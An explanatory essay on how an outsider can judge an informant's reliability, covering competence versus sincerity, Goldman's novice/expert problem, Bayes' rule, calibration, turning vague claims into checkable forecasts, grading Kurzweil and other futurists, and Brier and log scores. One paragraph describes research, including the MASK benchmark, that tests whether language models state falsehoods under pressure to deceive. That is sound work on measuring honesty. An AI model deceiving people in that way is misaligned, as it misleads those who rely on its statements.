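# Judging an informant's reliability from outside: predictions, questioning, admitted limits and track record

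## What an outsider can know about an informant

An informant is any person or system whose statements someone else relies on, such as a witness in court, a doctor, a weather forecaster or a chatbot. The evaluator is the outsider who has to decide how far to rely on those statements. The evaluator usually cannot see how the informant arrived at an answer, and often cannot check the answer either, since people rarely need to ask about things they can check themselves. The evaluator must therefore judge from how the informant's earlier statements turned out, how it handles questioning, what it admits it does not know, and what other sources report.

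Reliability here means the share of an informant's answers that are right, on a stated class of questions. The class matters because a psychiatrist could be very reliable on the side effects of a drug and poor at predicting which patients will relapse. Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, names stock brokerage, clinical psychiatry and long-term political forecasting as fields where experts generally do no better than novices, and reports that empirical researchers agree that the cause is too little feedback to learn from. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* similarly holds that real expertise develops only where cues and outcomes go together regularly enough for someone to learn the connection. An evaluator can therefore form a rough expectation of an informant's reliability before hearing any answers, by asking whether anyone could have learned to answer questions of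 this kind.

### Competence and sincerity

An informant is dependably right only if it knows the answer (competence) and says what it knows (sincerity). Failing at either produces the same false statement. An eyewitness who misread a number plate in the dark and a car dealer who keeps quiet about a failing gearbox both leave the listener believing something false, though only the dealer knew the truth.

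A record of right and wrong answers does not show whether an informant's errors come from ignorance or lying. Suppose an informant forms the right belief on 90% of yes/no questions and reports its belief faithfully 90% of the time, with its lies falling at random. It will answer 82% of questions correctly: 81% where its belief is right and it reports it, plus 1% where its belief is wrong and it lies. A perfectly sincere informant whose beliefs are right 82% of the time has the same record. The difference matters later because real lies, unlike these, cluster where the liar has something to gain, so a good record on harmless questions is weak evidence about answers to questions where lying could be profitable.

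Researchers make the same distinction for AI systems. As *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) recounts, Evans and colleagues in 2021 called a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. *Honesty and Its Limits* requires more than that, including adequate evidence for what one says. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests the distinction by asking a model a question neutrally, to bring out its belief, and also under a prompt that gives it a reason to deceive. Testers measure honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. The method works only if the neutral answer shows what the model believes. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes read from a model's internal workings what it takes to be true, but where they cannot, honesty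 has no operational definition. An evaluator working only from outside can measure how often the informant is right, but mostly has to infer why it goes wrong.

### The novice and the two experts

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave the problem its standard form. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to judge between them. A scientist assessing a colleague can compare the colleague's views with his own. Plato had already asked how a layman could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Shortly before Goldman wrote, John Hardwig had concluded that lay trust in experts is blind, and Goldman wanted to show that it need not be. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who rate experts (including credentials), the experts'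 interests and biases, and their track records.

The experts' arguments are the most obvious evidence and the least helpful. A novice has no way to tell whether most of an expert's premises, which Goldman calls esoteric, are true. She can still compare how the experts argue. If one has a rebuttal for every point and the other never manages one, Goldman counts that as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Quickness and polish are weaker signs, since coached witnesses have both. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that any of these signs carries substantial weight, because a quack may perform as well as a competent expert or better. Chatbots add to this doubt. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) points out that most citizens have never before met a machine whose use of language lets it pass for a human expert. Fluent technical talk from a person at least suggests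 some years spent around a field, but a language model can produce it on nearly any subject, whether or not what it says is right.

Agreement and credentials both depend on the judgment of other experts. Agreement adds support only to the extent that the others judged for themselves, so a guru's disciples add no support to what the guru says. A credential is a kind of agreement given in advance, by certifiers who were satisfied that the trainee had mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. It also becomes a less reliable guide over time. Grundmann cites Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

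An informant's interests are often easier for a novice to find out about than anything else on the list. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Lying could produce that gap, but so could honest wishful thinking, or companies choosing to fund studies of drugs they already expected to do well. The figures are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show how many of the company studies were wrong. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post on judging experts, distinguishes the incentive to learn the truth from the incentive to pass it on undistorted. A company's own scientist may have a strong incentive to learn the truth but little incentive to report it accurately. Finding no conflict of interest proves little about reliability because, as Grundmann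 notes, people who know nothing about a subject can be honest and impartial too.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check some past claims even if she couldn't assess them when they were made, because a claim can be out of reach at one time and open to everyone at another. For example, ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. If somebody's predictions of this kind keep turning out right, the novice can infer that this person has some way of knowing that she lacks, even if she never learns what it is. She can judge repairs in the same way, since she can tell when the air conditioning starts working again even if she didn't know what would fix it. Guesswork is an unlikely explanation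 for repeated success when there are thousands of possible answers, as there are for a doctor choosing a medicine. Once a few experts have proved themselves, the novice also has some reason to trust their pupils and the people they vouch for.

Goldman admits that a juror cannot collect the witnesses' track records. Grundmann adds that history, philosophy and mathematics make few predictions of this sort, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople cannot follow the results. He recommends that laypeople rely on consensus among scientists instead, as long as science selects its members properly. This is good advice for questions that a whole field has studied, but it doesn't help with a lone informant on a question nobody else has examined.

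### Can a novice use these tests?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones and that people use them. But he denies that they can help a novice who is really at a loss, because applying each of them well takes the expertise she lacks. A well-prepared industry spokesman will out-argue a real scientist who is a poor debater. Judging whether the experts in a field defer to each other too much requires knowing how much deference is normal there, which varies by field. Each side of the climate dispute accuses the other of having financial motives, and each can point to people with excellent credentials.

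Levy thinks track records are little better, since the parties often dispute what counts as success. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Even in the easier case of the garage, brakes that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy concludes that people use the tests to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong institutions can apply all five tests conscientiously and still believe the wrong people.

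Levy (2026) extends the point to public debate in a later paper, *Social Epistemic Warrant?*. A layperson who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one also cannot tell a real answer from an evasion. She can sometimes reason instead that experts would have dealt with a good objection by now. This reasoning works only if the experts do respond to good objections and she would hear if they changed their minds. Those conditions are plausible for the broad outlines of climate science but implausible for the date of a Bronze Age eruption. She cannot tell by reflection alone whether they hold, and people who trust bad experts reason in the same way.

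Levy's argument leaves outsiders able to know more about an informant than the title of his 2024 paper suggests. In *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), a reply to critics, he says he does not doubt that laypeople get knowledge from experts or that they are rationally justified in it. He had also conceded in 2024 that some track records are open and easy to read, but he added that disputes with such records tend not to last, so people have usually already applied the test where it would help. That is a fair point about long-running public controversies, which supply most of his examples. It applies much less to a new informant with no record yet, or to one whom the evaluator can ask for predictions that will come due next month. The eclipse test requires no prior trust in anyone's institutions, and an evaluator can set up more tests like it consistently with Levy's argument.

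Even track records that everyone can see can mislead people who act on them too early. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated scientists estimating the bias of a coin, each with a perfect view of everyone's past predictions. When they shifted their beliefs towards those of the best performers, the group became less accurate than when everyone worked alone, because some early leaders had been lucky and their errors spread. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited fifty tosses before listening to each other.

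### What one report is worth

An evaluator who knows something about an informant's past errors can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to assess its next statement. Suppose that 10% of claims of a certain kind are true, and that the informant affirms 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. If it affirms one of these claims, the probability that the claim is true is one in three.

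Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and the informant affirms 90 of those. It also affirms 180 of the 900 false ones. That makes 270 yeses, of which 90 are correct, so the claim now has a probability of 33%:

P(true | yes) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 4.5 gives 1 to 2, or 33% again. If the claim had started at 50%, the same report would have raised it to 82%. People tend to find 33% surprisingly low for an informant that recognises nine true claims in ten. It is that low because false claims are so common here that the informant's false alarms outnumber its hits two to one.

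A statement with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, however confident the informant sounds. If a car dealer would say the gearbox is in good condition whether or not it is, his statement has a ratio of 1, and the buyer learns nothing from it even though the dealer knows the truth.

This is also why a hit rate, the share of answers that were right, is not enough, and the evaluator needs the two error rates separately. The informant in the example gets 810 of the 1,000 claims right, or 81%. One that says no to everything gets 90% right, but its answers are worthless. Another that denied every true claim and affirmed a tenth of the false ones would also score 81%, but every claim it affirmed would be false.

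The outsider also needs to know which questions the informant took on. Grundmann describes a person who suspends judgement on almost everything and so is hardly ever wrong. This person has a very high ratio of true beliefs to false ones but is not an expert, because expertise includes being able to answer many questions. Conversely, Huang observes that a top scientist who works only on extremely hard problems may have a worse record than a lesser scientist.

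### Calibration and discrimination

Many informants give a probability instead of a yes or no, and an outsider can judge them on calibration and discrimination. An informant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it puts at 80% come true. Discrimination is how well its stated confidence separates claims that come true from claims that don't.

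Three hypothetical weather forecasters predict rain over the same 200 days. It rains on 60 of them, matching the historical frequency of 30%. The days fall into two groups that a skilled forecaster can tell apart in advance.

| Forecaster | Stated chance on 50 days (rain fell on 45) | Stated chance on 150 days (rain fell on 15) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | Yes | No |
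| Ben | 90% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | 60% | 40% | No | Yes |

Ana gives the historical frequency of rain as her forecast every day. She is well calibrated, since it rained on exactly 30% of the days to which she gave 30%, but her forecasts add nothing to what an almanac provides. Ben is the better forecaster to hire. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, measures both calibration and informativeness and would rank him first.

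An evaluator who has kept a record of Carla's forecasts can easily correct them by reading her 60% as 90% and her 40% as 10%, as long as her habits don't change. This kind of correction won't work for Ana, because she gives the same forecast before wet days as before dry ones.

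## Turning an informant's statements into predictions that can fail

Ana, Ben and Carla were easy to judge because each gave a number every day and anyone could see whether it rained. Few informants are that specific. If a consultant says the housing market "looks fragile", or a chatbot says a new policy "could have serious consequences", no later event can show that the statement was wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) requires a prediction to constrain what one expects to see. An evaluator who wants a track record must first get statements that do this.

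### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose an informant says that AI will soon disrupt law firms. The evaluator can turn this claim into a checkable prediction in the following steps, preferably with the informant's agreement at each one.

1. Pick one meaning. "Disrupt" could mean fewer jobs, lower fees or bankrupt firms. The informant says it means jobs.
2. Fix a date. "Soon" becomes December 2028.
3. Choose a measure and a threshold. The number of jobs must fall by at least 10% from its level in December 2026.
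4. Name the source that will settle it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly count of jobs in legal services, most of them in law firms. It also revises old figures, so both counts will come from its tables as they stand on March 31, 2029.
5. Decide what happens in unclear cases. If the Bureau drops or redefines the series, the question is void. If jobs fall because of a recession, the prediction still counts as right.
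6. Ask for a probability. The informant says 30%.
7. Record all of this where neither side can edit it, for example in an email to a third person.

Steps 1 to 5 produce the resolution criteria, the rule fixed in advance for judging the prediction right or wrong. Step 6 often brings a surprise. Here, the informant said AI "will" disrupt law firms but, at least on this reading, gives it a 30% chance. One outcome cannot refute a 30% forecast, so the evaluator needs to score many such predictions together.

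The rewritten claim is only about jobs, whereas the original was about AI. A recession could make the new claim true even if AI had no effect, and AI could transform legal work while firms keep hiring. The evaluator can reduce the first problem by asking whether legal jobs will fall by 10 percentage points more than jobs in other professional services. To address the second, she needs more questions, perhaps one on fees and one on hours billed.

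Even professionals find it hard to foresee unclear cases. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a sample question from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015: would a violent incident in the South China Sea kill at least one person in 2013? The question has a place, a date and a threshold, but somebody still has to decide whether a fatal fight between two sailors on the same boat would count.

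The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, follows most of this procedure. It gives each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline, never edits the wording afterwards, and publishes a reason for every mark. A prediction that pointed the right way but failed a specific condition is marked "partial". Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is 48% on full hits and 57% with half credit for partials. Half credit matters much more for the 2025 predictions alone, where two hits, five partials and three misses give 20% without it and 45% with it.

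An uneditable record matters because people sometimes change the dates of their predictions. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He later changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s", according to a 2022 essay on futurists by the programmer Dan Luu. Anyone with an old copy of the book can catch this change, but people don't keep old copies of web pages and chat logs the way they keep books.

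### Words for probability

Many informants prefer to express probabilities in words, which are less informative than they sound. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes how he learned this while helping to write US intelligence estimates. In March 1951 his office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, but the planners had assumed something much lower. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their numbers ran from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they hadn't noticed while working on the text together.

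No attack came, so the estimate looks good in hindsight if "serious possibility" meant 20% and bad if it meant 80%. Its writers had never agreed on a number, so nobody could score the estimate without choosing one.

Kent and a colleague proposed a fixed vocabulary:

| Phrase | Intended probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
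| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Some colleagues liked the table, many laughed at it, and those Kent called "poets" argued that it made language seem more precise than it is. He conceded one strong point to them, that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning however well the writer has defined it.

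Later measurements support him on the size of the problem. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of intelligence staff that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They broadly agreed on "better than even" and disagreed widely about the rest. A glossary will not fix this if readers keep their own meanings, so the evaluator should ask for a number. If she has only an old text, she can score it under a low and a high reading and see whether her verdict changes.

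### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock used questions of this kind to test political experts on a large scale. Over nearly 20 years he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that each question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each was. A question might ask whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, so that any result would match one of the outcomes.

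*Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's research, gives the total as 28,000 predictions. Press accounts give 82,361, apparently because they count the three probabilities in each answer separately. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, which here means giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. They were usually less accurate than simple extrapolation, which assumes recent trends will continue. Experts with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than less famous ones.

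Other people did even worse than the experts, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, so the common summary that the study shows experts know nothing goes too far. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock's sample suffered from severe selection because Tetlock had avoided questions that experts would find silly, such as whether printing huge amounts of money would raise prices. The objection is good, but it narrows the finding more than it weakens it. Clients and television audiences mostly ask experts about open questions, and on those the experts added little to a trend line.

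Tetlock also asked experts why their confident forecasts had failed. Few concluded that they had misunderstood politics. Some said that a condition of the forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had upset it. Others said that the event had almost happened. An expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could cite the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said that they had only been early, or that they had made the right mistake, since it was safer to overrate the Soviet threat than to underrate it. Some said that nobody can predict politics, though they had not said this when they made the forecast.

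Some of these excuses are true. The Quebec vote was close, and a 45% forecast of secession was reasonable. But experts seldom volunteered that one of their successes had almost been a failure, and excusing near misses while counting lucky hits makes any forecaster look more accurate than they are. The evaluator can deal with most of this in advance. If a forecast depends on a condition, she can write the condition into the resolution criteria and void the question if the condition isn't met. If the informant is unsure of the date, it can give separate probabilities for 2028, 2030 and 2035.

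### Grading old predictions

Evaluators often have only an informant's old books and interviews, with no resolution criteria, so the result depends heavily on who grades the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with many predictions about 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of them himself. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in total, and 3 wrong.

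In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong gave the same book to volunteers, who marked 42% of its predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group marked 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. The predictions he called "essentially correct" were ones he expected to come true within a year or two, and they add only eight points to his score. Armstrong had also allowed two extra years, until 2011. More of the gap seems to come from how they interpreted the wording. Kurzweil had predicted personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people wore iPods as pins and bought jackets with special pockets for gadgets. He also counted MP3 players and cameras as portable computers, and by that definition most portable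 computers had no keyboard, as he had predicted. Armstrong told volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction.

Even the number of predictions was a matter of judgment. Armstrong split the book into 172 and Kurzweil into 147, while IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites another self-assessment that counted 108. In one passage, Kurzweil predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads will still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. The passage scores 50% if it is counted as two predictions, but it is false if it is counted as one.

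Kurzweil could reply that the volunteers did not know which products were already on sale, and Armstrong did not test this. The two groups' scores also differed by 12 points, although their instructions were nearly the same. So the exercise doesn't settle whether Kurzweil's real score was 30% or 42%, but it makes 86% very hard to believe.

In 2022 two writers reached opposite conclusions about past futurists in general. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky asked a research firm, Arb, to grade the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, mostly about events at least 30 years ahead. He left ambiguous cases and near misses out of the success rate. The last column below counts them as misses.

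| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate if those are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The highest score among those he could grade was 10%. Kurzweil scored 7% (4 out of 59), on a different list of predictions from the one Kurzweil had graded.

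Much of this disagreement arises because the essays judge different people. Kurzweil is the only futurist both essays judge, and Luu accepts that the three science fiction writers would beat everyone on his own list even under stricter marking. The essays also use different standards. Luu drops ambiguous predictions but counts a near miss as a miss. He would also refuse to grade some predictions that Arb counts as successes, such as a statement that computers "may well" foster human creativity, since nothing could have made it false.

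Armstrong and Luu disagree about how to add up the same marks for Kurzweil's predictions. Armstrong had run a second round on the predictions for 2019, in which 12% of all the volunteers' marks were "true". Luu calls that figure meaningless because volunteers could skip questions. He averages the marks for each prediction instead, and only 3 of 105, or about 3%, round to "true". His complaint about skipping is weak here, since the 34 volunteers filled in 86% of the possible marks. His own method is also very demanding. If three quarters of the volunteers call a prediction true and the rest cannot decide, its average is on the borderline between "true" and "weakly true". The 12% is roughly how often a typical volunteer marked a prediction "true", and the 3% is the share of predictions that nearly all of them marked "true".

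Karnofsky and Luu still differ over what a good score would be. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for "fine" and relies on his impression of how hard the predictions were. He wants to know whether thoughtful people can foresee anything at all about the distant future, so Asimov's 44% on surprising predictions is encouraging. A score of 7% is useless for Luu's question, which is whether someone could have relied on the futurists' statements. Luu adds that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly dull ones, such as the economy not collapsing.

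Someone still has to choose the standard when a machine grades predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 extract and grade Asimov's predictions from one newspaper article. The models gave the same mark as Arb on 7 of 10 matched predictions and were generally harsher elsewhere. Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the marks closer to Arb's, so part of the agreement came from telling the models how strict to be. Both models have long since been overtaken, but a better one would still need somebody to decide whether a near miss counts.

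### Who chooses the questions

Caplan, who complained that Tetlock's questions were too hard, reports winning all 23 of his bets on questions he chose himself. Luu explains that Caplan waits for people to make extreme claims and then takes the safe side. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and Britain left on January 31 that year. His record still shows that he recognises a bad bet, so his taking one side is a reason to prefer that side. It shows much less about how he would do on questions somebody else had picked.

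An informant can raise its score substantially by choosing easier questions. One that is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones would score about 92% if it chose 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, but about 78% on an even mix.

The tournament that included the South China Sea question reduced this problem. The intelligence community, not the forecasters, supplied the roughly 500 questions, according to Wharton Magazine's *How to see the future and know it when you see it*. AI Impacts notes that the organisers also chose questions for which a sensible forecast lay between 10% and 90%, which removed the safe bets. Scores from such a tournament therefore look worse than a pundit's, even if the forecasters are better.

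An evaluator should set the questions herself, or take them from a third party, and draw them from the area where she will need the informant's help. This applies to AI systems as much as to people. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that language models' forecasting ability varies sharply with the subject and with how the question is framed, so a model with a good record on elections may not forecast currencies well.

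Sometimes the informant has already chosen which predictions to make, as Kurzweil had. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested asking non-experts in advance which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with, then later comparing their scores with his to show which predictions were easy. Other readers replied that agreeing with a prediction is much easier than thinking of it. They have a point, since an informant who notices what nobody else is asking about is worth listening to. The evaluator can allow for this by letting the informant add its own questions and scoring them separately from the evaluator's own.

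### When the informant will not commit

If an informant refuses to give a date or a number, the evaluator can ask for an easier commitment. In *Predictions scorecard 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) grades predictions he made in 2018. For many of them, he gave only a "no earlier than" year. Someone who has no idea when robots will do the laundry may still be sure that it won't be within five years. The evaluator can also ask what the informant would be surprised to see next year, or write her own version of the claim and ask whether it is a fair reading. If the informant rejects every version, the evaluator leaves the claim out of the track record and notes the refusal, so that nobody can later count the claim as a success.

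An informant who refuses may still be knowledgeable, and the claim may still be true. Kent wanted to keep the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and hoped that readers would respond by making contingency plans. People can also know how something will end without knowing the steps. A chess coach can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to name the tenth move. Some informants also work for employers who never punish vague forecasts but do punish wrong ones.

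Refusing to commit to a date or measure is more damaging when the informant still wants credit for foresight. Luu found that futurists often made vague predictions and then claimed success when anything similar happened. A consultant might advertise the upheavals he foresaw and say that law firms are finished, but reject every date and measure as unfair. He may still be right, but if he would say the same whether or not law firms were in trouble, his statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

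## Scoring past predictions and telling skill from luck

Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator can score an informant's probabilities, but one obvious method rewards exaggeration. It awards the probability the informant gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, explains the flaw with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% earns 0.80. An informant who wants a high score will therefore give more extreme probabilities than it believes, and the evaluator won't learn what it really believes.

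A proper scoring rule removes any incentive for forecasters to misreport their beliefs, because they get their best expected score by reporting them truthfully. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a single yes/no question, the Brier score is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Many tournaments add the squared error for "no" to the squared error for "yes", which doubles every score, so an evaluator needs to know which version each published figure uses before comparing them.

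Suppose an informant believes that an event has probability p but states q. The score it expects is:

E = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
 = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The informant can't control the first term. The second term is zero if the informant states its true belief and positive otherwise. An informant that believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.25 if it says 90%. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) uses the same algebra with p as the true probability. The first term is then the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so in the long run differences in score reflect how far each person's forecasts are from the true probabilities.

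The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the informant gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. By Metaculus's figures, an informant who raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

In the following example, Dan and Eva forecast the same ten events. Both favor the correct outcome on nine and the wrong outcome on the tenth, but Dan is more confident.

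| Questions | Outcome | Dan's forecast | Brier | Log | Eva's forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Happened | 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 | 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 5 to 9 | Did not happen | 10% | 0.01 | −0.11 | 30% | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 10 | Happened | 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Average | | | 0.107 | −0.56 | | 0.130 | −0.44 |

Dan has the better (lower) Brier score, and Eva has the better (higher) log score. The rankings differ because of question 10. If Dan had said 10% there instead of 1%, he would have won on both scores. If he had said 0%, his Brier score would hardly have changed, but his log score would have been minus infinity, and no number of later successes could have raised it.

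Real rankings can differ just as much. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One person who liked extreme forecasts came third under the Brier score and last under the log score. Ten people is a small group, and earlier researchers had usually found that the choice of rule mattered little. Still, the evaluator should choose a rule before she sees any scores, based on how much a confident mistake would harm her. If she would treat a 1% risk of fire as zero and leave a building uninsured, the log score suits her better.

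### Splitting the score into parts

A Brier score doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. The evaluator can find out by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and how often the events in that group happened. Discrimination, which many authors call resolution, is the average squared gap between the frequency of events in each group and the overall frequency, b. Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), the score of someone who forecasts b every time.

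For the three weather forecasters introduced earlier, it rained on 30% of days, so base uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always 30%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben (90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Carla (60% or 40%) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Carla scores worse than Ben only because of calibration error, and even uncorrected she beats Ana.

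Splitting the score into parts is less reliable for short or mixed records. An informant who says 80% three times cannot be right 80% of the time, so it will seem miscalibrated whatever it knows. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add that an overall frequency means little when the questions range from elections to disease counts. Asking whether a government will fall, instead of whether it will survive, changes how often the answer is "yes", which changes the parts but not the total score. They suggest averaging the results over the ways of labelling the answers.

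### Baselines, peers and skipped questions

Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* imagines an oracle that advertises a Brier score of 0.085. You can't tell from the score alone whether the oracle is wise or the questions were easy, because a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would also score 0.085 on questions where those probabilities were about 91% or 9%.

One solution is to compare the informant with a baseline, a simple rival that it should be able to beat. The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the informant removes:

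Skill score = 1 − (informant's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Ben's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.21 = 57% when the baseline is the frequency of rain, while Carla's is 14% and Ana's is zero. If the baseline were a constant forecast of 50%, Ana would score 16% for copying an almanac. Tetlock's political experts similarly looked slightly skilled compared with chance but not with a trend line. The evaluator should use the best forecast she could easily get without the informant as her baseline. She should fix it in advance from older data, since nobody knows in January how often it will rain that year.

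Many questions have no historical frequency, but other people's forecasts can show how hard they were. Suppose an informant is scored on a scale where lower is better, and gets 0.20 on a question where others averaged 0.30 and 0.05 on one where they averaged 0.02. Relative to the others, the informant did worse on the second question, despite the better score. A peer score measures this difference. Metaculus calculates it as 100 times the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the peer scores on each question add up to zero. A good peer score only shows that the informant beat those peers, who may not have been very good.

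Questions also get easier as the deadline approaches, so an informant who answers a week before an election has an advantage over one who answered in spring. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared a simple average of difficulty-adjusted scores with two statistical models that adjust for both difficulty and timing. One of the models also gives extra weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Among volunteers in a US government tournament, the simple average had a correlation of 0.28 with accuracy on later questions, against 0.36 and 0.41 for the models. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, so most evaluators can use the simpler one.

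The evaluator also needs a rule for skipped questions. If she ignores them, an informant can rank first with five lucky answers. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of their peers on it (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Metaculus gives zero for the time before someone's first forecast, which on its peer score is an average performance. An evaluator with a single informant and no peers can use the baseline's forecast for skipped questions.

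Filling gaps in this way rightly pulls short records towards the middle, but it also rewards informants for skipping questions on which they expect to do worse than the median. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people who answered more questions had somewhat worse average scores, perhaps because choosy forecasters kept to subjects they knew. The score should therefore appear with the number of questions answered.

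### How long a record must be

Ten questions are too few to tell whether Dan is better than Eva. His Brier score is better by 0.023 on average, but the difference on single questions ranges from 0.08 in his favour to 0.49 in hers. The standard deviation of the difference, which measures how much it varies between questions, is 0.18. Dividing this by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard error, the typical amount by which luck shifts the average. The result is 0.18/√10 = 0.057, more than twice Dan's lead.

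Statisticians commonly take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the number of questions needed is:

n = (2 × 0.2 / gap)²

A true gap of 0.05 equals two standard errors after 64 questions, and a true gap of 0.02 equals two standard errors after 400. But even with 400 questions, a true gap of 0.02 will, by chance, produce an observed gap below two standard errors about half the time. The evaluator would need nearly 800 questions for a four-in-five chance that the observed gap exceeds two standard errors.

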